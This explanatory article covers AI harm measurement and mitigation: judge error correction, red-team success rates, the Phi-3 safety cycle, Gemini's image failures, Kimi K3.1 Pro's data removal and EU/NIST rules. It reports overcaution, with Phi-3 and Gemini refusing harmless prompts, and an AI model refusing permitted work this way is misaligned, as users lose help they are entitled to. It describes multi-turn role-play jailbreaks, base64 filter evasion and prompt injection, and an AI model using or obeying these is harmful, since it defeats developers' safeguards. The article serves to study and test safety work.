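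To check GPT-4 as a judge, the researchers had people score 266 answers from 1 to 5 on whether the source documents supported them. GPT-4 gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one point 80.5% of the time. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would come within one point of any human score from 3 to 5, so the 80.5% figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also did not measure how often two people agreed with each other.

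They then tested three models, which they didn't name. These are some of the defect rates:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Reproducing songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Reproducing news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Leaking its instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

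Magooda and colleagues concluded that Models 2 and 3 might suit real products better, partly because they reproduced less protected material. They did reproduce less from songs and news, but Model 1 reproduced less from books. The paper also doesn't give the number of conversations behind each rate, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 14.9% and 13.2% is more than chance. The researchers suspected that their tests were too coarse, because Models 2 and 3 had identical rates for each of the three kinds of protected material.

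They also acknowledged that GPT-4 sometimes labelled the same text differently on a second pass, so they ran it several times (five or seven, for example) and took the most common answer. They noted that a simulated user may not write like a real one, particularly one from a group whose way of speaking the model handles badly, and that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed the tests in this set.

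### Why people should label first

Microsoft now tells its Azure customers to measure harms by hand before they automate. The main reason, according to its training page *Measure potential harms*, is that a small manual test shows whether the results are consistent and the criteria well defined. If two colleagues read the same 50 replies and disagree about ten, they can discuss those ten and clarify the rule. If an automated judge labelled 50,000 replies using the same rule, the team might never learn that it was vague.

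Manual checking also suits early work on a particular problem. Microsoft's Azure guidance suggests testing each fix by hand on a small dataset until the harm no longer appears, and only then moving to automated measurement. This is convenient for developers, but it is weak evidence that a fix worked, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. Larger automated tests cover more cases and can catch a harm that returns after an update. People should still spot-check the automated judge, and Ray reports that groups of experts regularly audit Microsoft's.

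### Current tools

By 2026 Microsoft had automated much of the preparation too. RAMPART, one of its tools, turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), which the company released as open source in June 2026, starts from a written description of how a system should behave. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how a language model expands this description into an explicit definition and then into a list of permissible and impermissible behaviours, which developers and policy experts can edit. The software generates test cases across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of user or the tools available, then runs them and records the system's actions as well as its words. Finally, a judge model labels each run, citing the rule it applied and the turn or action that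 determined the label.

Microsoft's example is a travel planner that shouldn't invent flight prices, exceed the user's budget or obey instructions hidden in search results. A developer can use the record of the planner's actions to check whether it looked up a price or made it up.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the first stage of measurement, defining the concept. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, both with a single prompt and with a procedure in which several AI agents reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and drafted and criticised a definition. For each concept, one human expert scored both results, along with a definition that the researchers had adapted from a published paper. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 out of 5 for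 clarity. For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity and the multi-agent procedure scored 1. The AI versions were better at drawing fine distinctions, scoring 3 or 4 where the adapted definitions scored 1. Scores from two experts, both co-authors, are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to treat an AI-written definition as a draft.

Microsoft's internal tests of ASSERT are more encouraging. Across five kinds of behaviour and three target models, its test sets covered about 20% more of what they were meant to test than those from an in-house alternative, and produced about 50% more cases worth inspecting. On more than ten concepts, the judges typically agreed with human labellers 80–90% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other about 90%. Microsoft warns that judges can be unreliable on subtle or specialised distinctions, and that synthetic conversations can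 miss failures that appear only in real use.

Agreement rates like these can mislead when a harm is rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, a judge that clears every reply will be right 98% of the time but miss every harmful one. A team therefore needs to measure both the share of harmful replies that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and the share of harmless replies that it clears (its specificity).

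### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With those two figures, a team can correct the judge's count. Suppose that a judge flags 40 of 1,000 replies, and that earlier checks against human labels showed it catching 90% of harmful replies and clearing 98% of harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.) The flagged replies are a mixture of real catches and false alarms. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, then

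0.04 = 0.90 × θ + 0.02 × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88 ≈ 2.3%.

About 23 of the 1,000 replies are harmful. The judge catches roughly 20 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 977. Half its flags are false alarms because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones, even though it rarely flags a harmless reply. Magooda and colleagues advised treating the harm their judge found as a lower bound, since missing a harm is worse than a false alarm. That may be prudent, but in this example the raw rate of 4% is nearly twice the corrected rate of about 2.3%.

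The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation in general form.

The 2.3% is still an estimate from a sample. Another 1,000 replies from the same system might have produced 30 flags or 50. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.7%. This interval assumes the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, but the team estimated those from a sample too. If people had labelled 100 harmful and 500 harmless replies to estimate those rates, the interval would widen to roughly 0.3% to 4.2%. With only 100 harmless replies, it would run from zero to above 5%. Labelling more harmless replies helps most here, because a small error in the false-alarm rate affects nearly the whole test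 set.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On a human-labelled set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then randomly redrew the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, corrected the result each time, and used the middle 95% of the corrected results as the uncertainty range.

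*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator gets small. If a judge caught only 60% of harmful replies and cleared only 70% of harmless ones, the denominator would be 0.3, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. The formula can even give an impossible result. If the judge in the example had cleared 95% of harmless replies instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be about −1%. A negative rate is probably due to chance or to error rates that don't fit these replies.

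The correction also treats the human labels as correct. It can adjust for the judge's disagreements with the labellers, but if the labellers used a poor definition, the corrected rate will include their errors.

### Why 2.3% is not the prevalence

The 2.3%, like the 8% for the demeaning chatbot, is a failure rate on provocative test prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that a developer who uses red-team prompts to estimate harm in ordinary use is likely to "vastly overestimate" it. Suppose only one real conversation in 1,000 touches on the subject, and the chatbot fails in 2.3% of those. The harm then occurs in about one conversation in 44,000. Even that estimate may still be too high, since it assumes that real users ask questions as provocative as the team's.

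A developer can estimate how common a harm is by labeling a random sample of real conversations, as OpenAI has done for some harms. Before release, there are no real conversations to sample. Wallach and colleagues point out that replaying messages users sent to an older chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received. Simulated users can respond to the new system, but the developer then has to show that they behave like real users.

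A test-set rate is still useful for other purposes, such as improving a mitigation. That work requires plenty of failures to study, and a random sample of ordinary conversations might contain none.

### When red-team success rates can be compared

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that they got a system to fulfil. Comparing these rates is one way to judge whether one system is safer than another or whether a mitigation worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that such comparisons are sound only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

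Their clearest example of the first problem concerns two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In a published comparison, one method succeeded on 89% of goals and the other on 31%. But the first counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second got only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The researchers then put 160 prompts from another study to Meta's Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, and succeeded on 83%. The best sophisticated attack in the other study had reached 88%.

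The choice of prompts can also undermine validity. The same 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any company would forbid. The researchers judged that only one of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly did so.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates of harm can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Researchers have found a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook a distinctive but safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful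 one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The same problem can arise when a team compares a system with its earlier version. A mitigation might teach a chatbot to explain why a stereotype is false, and a judge that flags any mention of the stereotype would mark the improved replies as harmful. So the team should keep the prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of success the same, and check the judge against human labels on both versions. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need these controls, since one good example is enough.

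### Can a contested idea have a failure rate?

Some people will object that a figure like 2.3% makes a disputed idea look settled. Truong and colleagues, who work outside Microsoft, note that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness in AI, and warn that arbitrary metrics can create a false sense of security. Hate speech is also hard to define. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of their argument, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) contrast a definition based on promoting violence with one based on denying vulnerable groups their basic standing. A sneering reply that threatens nobody might count as hate speech only under the second definition.

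Wallach and colleagues argue that any measurement has to favour some meanings over others, and that writing the choice down lets other people contest it. They don't claim that this removes disputes over meaning. They say their framework is not a panacea, and expect that it will often reveal how far an evaluation falls short of what its designers wanted. They also say that a measurement should always come with its definition, its instrument and an account of how the team checked its validity.

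This is a good answer for anyone who reads the definition, but many people who use a measurement inside a company won't. Wallach said on the podcast that colleagues who don't know how an instrument works still have to interpret its results. A manager who sees only "2.3%" can't tell that the figure depends on whether the sentence about Sally counts, that the prompts were meant to provoke, or that the true rate could plausibly be 0.3% or 4.2%. When two definitions are defensible, a team could label the same replies under each and report both rates. If the rates are far apart, the manager will at least know that the choice of definition matters more than the precision of either figure.

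## How are mitigations chosen and tested?

Once a team has measured how often a harm occurs, it has to decide where in the product to reduce it. Microsoft advises its Azure customers to plan for four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and "positioning", which is the information that users receive. The choice depends partly on what the team can change. A firm that rents a model through Azure can quickly rewrite its system prompt but mostly can't change the model's training. Microsoft suggests that such firms learn about the developer's work on the model and try several versions, since a harm can appear differently in each.

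### The four layers and how they fail

Changes to the model itself cover the widest range of requests. If the people who compare replies for fine-tuning consistently prefer a polite refusal to a demeaning joke, the model will tend to refuse requests for such jokes, even when a user words one in a way nobody anticipated. But this training rewards whatever labellers or users like, including flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Training also alters the whole model, so an improvement on one subject can change its replies on others.

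The safety system consists mainly of filters on inputs and outputs, like Bing's classifiers. Developers can adjust a filter without retraining the model, but they have to decide how strict to make it. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, and 100 of them are requests for help with a cyberattack. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand will stop 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting would stop more of both. Attackers can also disguise a request, for instance in base64, so that the filter misses it but the model can still decode it.

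At the application layer, a developer might add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to generalise about ethnic groups. Nothing enforces that line, and a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in an email, can override it. To defend against such attacks, Microsoft has improved the classifiers that detect them and added "spotlighting", a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text.

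Interface changes belong to the application layer too, and they limit the damage a bad output can do. If measurement shows that a system often gets numbers wrong, Microsoft suggests marking the numbers in its answers so that users know to check them. A developer can also prepare fixed answers to certain questions, or stop users from posting outputs to social media automatically. For agents, Microsoft offers controls that require approval before a sensitive or irreversible action. Marks and approvals work only if people pay attention, and someone who has approved many harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it.

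Positioning covers documentation, advice on writing prompts and plain statements of what the system does badly. It is probably the weakest layer, because many users won't read the advice and positioning does little to protect people who never use the product, such as those whose photographs someone else feeds into an undressing tool.

One layer can catch harmful replies that another misses. If a filter misses 10% of them, and a second, unrelated check misses 10% of what remains, only 1% get through. But if both checks misread the same slang, they will miss many of the same replies, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%. The team therefore has to test the whole product as well as each layer. It can also switch off one layer at a time to find out which layers improve results and which mostly add false alarms.

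### Holding a model back

A developer can delay a release if its other safeguards aren't good enough yet. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company first wants to improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei said these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

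A filter can become inadequate as the model becomes more capable, even if the filter itself gets no worse. Missing one harmful request in twenty might be tolerable when the model gives amateurish help, but intolerable when it can break into a hospital's network. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

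Pausing a model's release prevents public misuse more effectively than any filter while the pause lasts, because the public has no access to the model. It also has the largest side effect, since it prevents the public from using the model for anything good. A pause doesn't affect models already on sale or restrict how the company's own staff use the new one. Anthropic addressed this last problem separately by restricting internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

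Amodei's essay also covered a delay in training, which ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Delaying training postpones the creation of a more capable model, while pausing release withholds models that Anthropic has already developed.

A pause has a lasting effect only if the filters improve in the meantime. CyberScoop's report doesn't give the filters' scores or the standard they had to meet, so readers can't judge how far short they fell or what result would end the pause.

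### The Phi-3 cycle

Filters and pauses are most useful to a company that keeps control of its model. Microsoft gave up much of that control in April 2024 when it released the Phi-3 models, which other people could run on their own machines, including a smartphone for the smallest model. These users didn't have to use Microsoft's filters, so the company had to build much of the protection into the models themselves.

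Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how Microsoft did this with a "break-fix" cycle:

1. The developers assembled training data from public safety datasets, improving some of the answers with GPT-4, and added examples aimed at failures that the red team had reported.
2. They mixed these with their other training examples and fine-tuned the model, first on good replies and then on pairs of better and worse ones.
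3. They benchmarked several versions, trained on different mixtures of data, and chose candidates for release. They checked general quality as well as safety.
4. Microsoft's central AI Red Team attacked the candidates.
5. The developers used the weaknesses that emerged from the benchmarks and attacks to plan the next round of training.

The red team imitated attackers at two levels of skill. The less skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or over a conversation of several turns in which GPT-4 played the attacker. The more skilled attacker used encodings and published jailbreaks, or started with innocent questions and escalated gradually. Microsoft repeated the cycle several times, and Haider and colleagues found that this dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically could.

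To measure the effect, they gave the models prompts from the red team before and after several rounds. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. They point out that the rates are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harm. The reduction may be inflated too, because the red team's findings had shaped the training data, so many of the test problems may have been similar to ones the models had trained on. Testing with attacks the developers had never seen would have been stricter.

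Microsoft's automated tests suggest an improvement smaller than 75% on at least one measure. When simulated attackers tried to get the models to bypass their safety training, the three Phi-3 models failed 10.7% to 12.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an earlier small Microsoft model. Phi-2 is a different model, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison.

Some weaknesses also remained. When the red team tested one of the Phi-3.5 models, which followed in August 2024, the model usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks. But by role-playing with it over several turns, testers still got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried.

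All these figures are for small models from 2024. In its 2026 report, Microsoft still describes repeated rounds of testing, but it applies mitigations in more places. To prevent its MAI-Image models from producing prohibited pictures, it combined repeated safety tests with guardrails at several levels, from the models to the Bing Image Creator product. For its consumer chatbots, it lists system prompts, classifiers, set responses to signs of self-harm, age-based access and parental controls. A company can put this many layers around a product it runs itself, but Haider and colleagues could only recommend that people who download a model add their own classifiers and other safeguards.

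### When a fix causes new problems

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on most safety tests, so a team also has to measure how a mitigation affects the model's responses to acceptable requests. Haider and colleagues used XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, to test for exaggerated caution. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, for example, is harmless but contains an alarming word.

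| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), from Meta | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused almost no prompts, while Phi-3-small refused nearly every unsafe prompt and more than a quarter of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues report this trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness across all the models they tested. They also say that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference. Llama 3 refused a few more of the unsafe prompts and only 6 of the 250 safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 31 safe prompts. Some models therefore manage the trade-off better than others, which a developer who looked only at the unsafe prompts would miss.

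Refusals are fairly easy to count, but Google had a less predictable problem in February 2024 with a feature that let its Gemini chatbot draw people. Image generators can produce narrow or stereotyped pictures, such as the male bosses and female secretaries that Microsoft's red team tested for, and Google tried to avoid this. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that the company wanted the feature to be able to show a range of people when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog.

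Google stopped Gemini's image tool from generating people about three weeks after launch. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics had complained of historically inaccurate pictures, particularly in how they showed the race of historical figures. Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. The tuning hadn't accounted for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

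An obvious test for narrow depictions would have missed the first problem. Suppose a team generates 50 pictures for each of several general prompts and measures how varied the people are. A model that varied people regardless of the request would do very well, and might even beat a model that behaved correctly. To catch the overcorrection, the team would need specific prompts, such as Raghavan's examples of "a white veterinarian with a dog" and people in particular historical settings. For these, the team should check whether the picture matches the request, and variety would sometimes count as a failure.

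To test for the second problem, the team would give the model ordinary, harmless prompts and count how many it refuses. They would also have to repeat the test after launch, because refusals could increase later. Raghavan doesn't say which tests Google had run, or why the model became more cautious. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

Users saw Gemini's failures and complained. An overcautious filter in a hiring tool or a medical assistant might go unnoticed for much longer, because the people it disadvantages may never learn what answer they should have received.

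### What removing training data did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A mitigation can also do too little, and the result depends heavily on what a developer compares it with. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the model's weights, the files that let other people run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that once such files spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the developer can't recall them. Moonshot therefore tried to weaken the model's hacking ability before release.

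*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the model's later training expanded. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

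Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. It had three attempts. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
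| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The first two rows measure the mitigation's effect. Moonshot compared similar versions of the same model, with and without the data removed, so the removal probably caused most of the 9.5-point gap. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. It still solved about four in five, so most of its hacking ability evidently didn't depend on the removed data. General programming skill seems the most likely source of the remaining ability.

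K3, in the last row, is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of removing hacking data. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its successor is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, which raised its abilities across the board. Comparing only these two models could therefore suggest that the removal made the model far better at hacking. Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 points above K3's. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

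Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the removal made a difference, because it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, and Moonshot says the model also remains behind the best closed ones. But the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. It is also little help in judging whether 81% is acceptable. Defenders still have to deal with what either K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's model can do, even if a criminal who can download both gains little from the second.

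The test may also overstate the protection against a patient attacker, who can make a few extra attempts with little effort. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, an 81% success rate over three attempts would imply a 42.5% chance of success on each one (1 − 0.19^(1/3)). Five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, more often than the unfiltered version did in three. The true figure would be lower, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released model may fail some of them however many attempts it gets.

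As with Gemini, the removal may have side effects. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But we can't tell whether the removal harmed ordinary programming without giving the unfiltered version the same test. The removal may also make the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably somewhat worse at finding them too.

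Outsiders can check part of this themselves. British and American government institutes had already tested K3's ability to build working attacks from known flaws, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anyone with the weights of K3.1 Pro can run similar tests, though repeating Moonshot's comparison would also require the unfiltered version. They could also train the released model on the kind of security material that Moonshot removed, as an attacker might. If a few days of inexpensive training brought the score back to 90%, the removal would have delayed attackers very little.

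## Are the stages meant to run in order?

The stages are mostly meant to run in order, but few published schemes require it. Microsoft recommends an order to its Azure customers and expects them to keep returning to earlier stages. NIST lets organisations carry out its functions in any order. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models is stricter. Companies that sign it promise not to proceed with a model until they have assessed its risks and judged them acceptable, though they can install safeguards much earlier.

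### Microsoft's advice to customers

In its guide to red teaming, Microsoft calls it a best practice to finish "an initial round of manual red teaming" before measuring systematically or putting mitigations in place. The first round produces the list of harms, which a team needs in order to know what to measure. This puts identification first but leaves open whether measurement or mitigation comes next. In another version of the Azure guidance, Microsoft says that it identifies risks, measures how prevalent they are, uses the results to decide which need attention, applies mitigations and then measures again.

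Testers keep finding harms after the first round. Microsoft tells teams to add these to their list of harms, write new metrics and test questions for them, and be willing to change which harms they deal with first.

Adding newly discovered harms to a test is sensible, but it can spoil a comparison. Suppose a chatbot gave 40 demeaning replies to 500 questions before a fix and 10 afterwards. Testers then discover a new kind of demeaning reply, and the team adds 100 questions about it, 40 of which get demeaning replies. The total is now 50 failures in 600, or 8.3%, slightly worse than the original 8%. A manager who saw only the totals would conclude that the fix had done nothing, when it had cut the original problem by three-quarters. The team should report the two sets separately or also run the new questions on the old version.

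Azure customers have some mitigation in place before they start identifying harms, because Microsoft supplies its models with default content filters. The guide suggests testing the model with these filters on to find the gaps.

Microsoft also changes the order in an emergency. If a product already in use causes an unexpected harm, Microsoft tells customers to block the offending prompts and responses as fast as they can, then investigate and find a lasting solution.

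### How the order worked for an image generator

Microsoft calls its process "ongoing, iterative" in its 2026 report, and the report's case studies group the stages differently. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, mapping and measuring share a heading, and managing has its own. For the MAI-Image models, mapping has its own heading, and measuring and managing share one.

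The account of MAI-Image-1 shows why measuring and mitigating harms are hard to separate. The developers first filtered the training data to remove material such as explicit violence. They tested the resulting model without external filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, tested again, and added detectors for the borderline cases that remained. After a public benchmark and a child safety review, they made the system stricter about pictures that might show children, and accepted that it would wrongly block some harmless ones.

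The first mitigation therefore came before there was a model to measure. Microsoft describes the test without filters as a baseline, and it is a good one for judging the filters. But it doesn't show what the data filtering achieved, because the model had already learned from the filtered data. To measure that, Microsoft would have needed to compare the model with a second one trained on the unfiltered data, roughly as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

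### NIST's "measure or manage"

NIST is much more explicit about order. According to its *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation with a governance structure in place can perform the functions "in any order across the AI lifecycle". NIST expects most users to "start with the map function and continue to measure or manage", but says the process should be iterative however they combine the functions.

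The "or" comes right after the sentence about any order, so it most naturally means that a team can go straight from mapping a risk to managing it, though it could be casual wording for "whichever comes next". NIST is describing what it expects most users to do, not recommending one route over the other.

Does this allow a team to skip measurement? It clearly allows a team to postpone it. Several of the more detailed entries in the framework bear on leaving it out altogether:

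- **Map 5.1** asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, based on sources such as incident reports and past uses of similar systems. A team that goes directly from "map" to "manage" should already have a rough estimate.
- **Measure 1.1** tells teams to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure.
- **Measure 2.6** expects a team to demonstrate that the system it is about to deploy is safe, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance.
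- **Manage 1.3** calls for responses to high-priority risks "as identified by the map function", with no mention of measurement.

The team with the demeaning chatbot would be following the framework well if it added an instruction on the afternoon of the tester's report, recorded that it hadn't measured the problem, and measured it the following week. Releasing the chatbot without ever measuring would be harder to reconcile with Measure 2.6, because one repaired transcript is very little evidence that the fix works. The framework is voluntary, and NIST accepts that some organisations will apply only parts of it, so a company could leave out Measure 2.6 without breaking any rule, although it would be ignoring good advice. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

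### "Iterative" doesn't mean "in any order"

Risk managers outside AI settled on similar language some time ago. ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risks of any kind. Its process involves identifying, analysing, evaluating and then treating risks. In the foreword to the current edition, ISO (2018) places "greater emphasis on the iterative nature of risk management" and notes that new knowledge can lead an organisation to revise its actions and controls at each stage. ASSP, a professional association for safety specialists, explains that the standard presents the process as sequential but treats it as iterative in practice.

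An iterative process can still have a fixed order, because a team can repeat the same stages in the same sequence. ISO and Microsoft mainly tell organisations to go back and revise their earlier work. NIST goes further by letting them choose where to begin.

### The EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is both iterative and ordered. It applies to models that can perform many tasks, and one of its three chapters covers "systemic risk", or large-scale harm from the most advanced of these models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as examples. A chatbot that occasionally demeans someone would probably not count as a systemic risk.

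Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks from its model.
2. It analyses each one, which includes testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it has set out and justified in a written framework.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

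Companies must do this at least once before they put a model on the market, though they needn't repeat earlier work that still applies. If the risks are unacceptable, they promise not to proceed with developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced them. Goal F1 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard, by contrast, lets a team that misses its targets release the product and explain why.

A signatory can't skip the second step, but it may express its estimate as a probability distribution or simply as a word such as "moderate". It also writes its own acceptance criteria, which must include a safety margin. A signatory with lax criteria could follow the four steps perfectly and in order, and still release a dangerous model.

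Under the Code, the decision to proceed has to wait for the third step, but not every safeguard does. Signatories commit to mitigation throughout a model's life, and the Code lists filtering the training data as one example. They also run lighter tests at chosen points during development and continue monitoring after release. The parts of the analysis may overlap.

### Who has to follow the Code?

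*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes itself as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

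The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

The Code has existed since July 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies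 whose models pose systemic risk.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. The newsletter also summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and who want the EU to be able to check those declarations. Without such checks, it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company assessed a risk before deciding to go ahead or wrote the assessment afterwards to justify the decision.

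### What really has to come first

Some steps depend on others, whatever order a company or regulator recommends. A team has to describe a harm before it can measure it, but it doesn't need to have seen an example. It could take "demeaning replies about disabled people" from an existing taxonomy, write 500 test questions, and find its first example while counting the model's failures. Outsiders found the racial gap in speech recognition in much the same way.

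To know whether a mitigation worked, a team needs results with and without it, but can collect them in either order. For example, it can install a filter on Monday and take its baseline on Friday, using a test copy with the filter switched off. Microsoft's guide also recommends testing versions of a product with and without mitigations.

How easily a team can recover a missing baseline depends on what it changed. It can remove a filter or a line in the system prompt in minutes. If it fine-tuned the model, it needs to have kept the old version. If it filtered the training data, it may have to train another model, which could be very expensive. A team that has to act quickly should therefore at least save a copy of what it is about to change.

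Prevalence in real use is harder to recover. Replaying old messages won't work, so the team would have to label a sample of stored conversations from before the change, if it kept any and its privacy rules allow it. Otherwise it could withhold the mitigation from a random group of users for a while, but this would be hard to justify for a serious harm.

Developers can install a mitigation without measuring a harm, and sometimes without identifying one. Microsoft suggests limiting the length of inputs and outputs where appropriate and launching products gradually, both of which can reduce harms that nobody has thought of. A more targeted fix requires at least a rough description of the harm. For example, developers would need some idea that a chatbot might generalise about ethnic groups before telling it not to.

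The strongest reason to run the stages in order is that developers need a measurement before they can make a decision that depends on a threshold. This reason applies much more to releasing a product than to repairing one.

### Does automation merge the first two stages?

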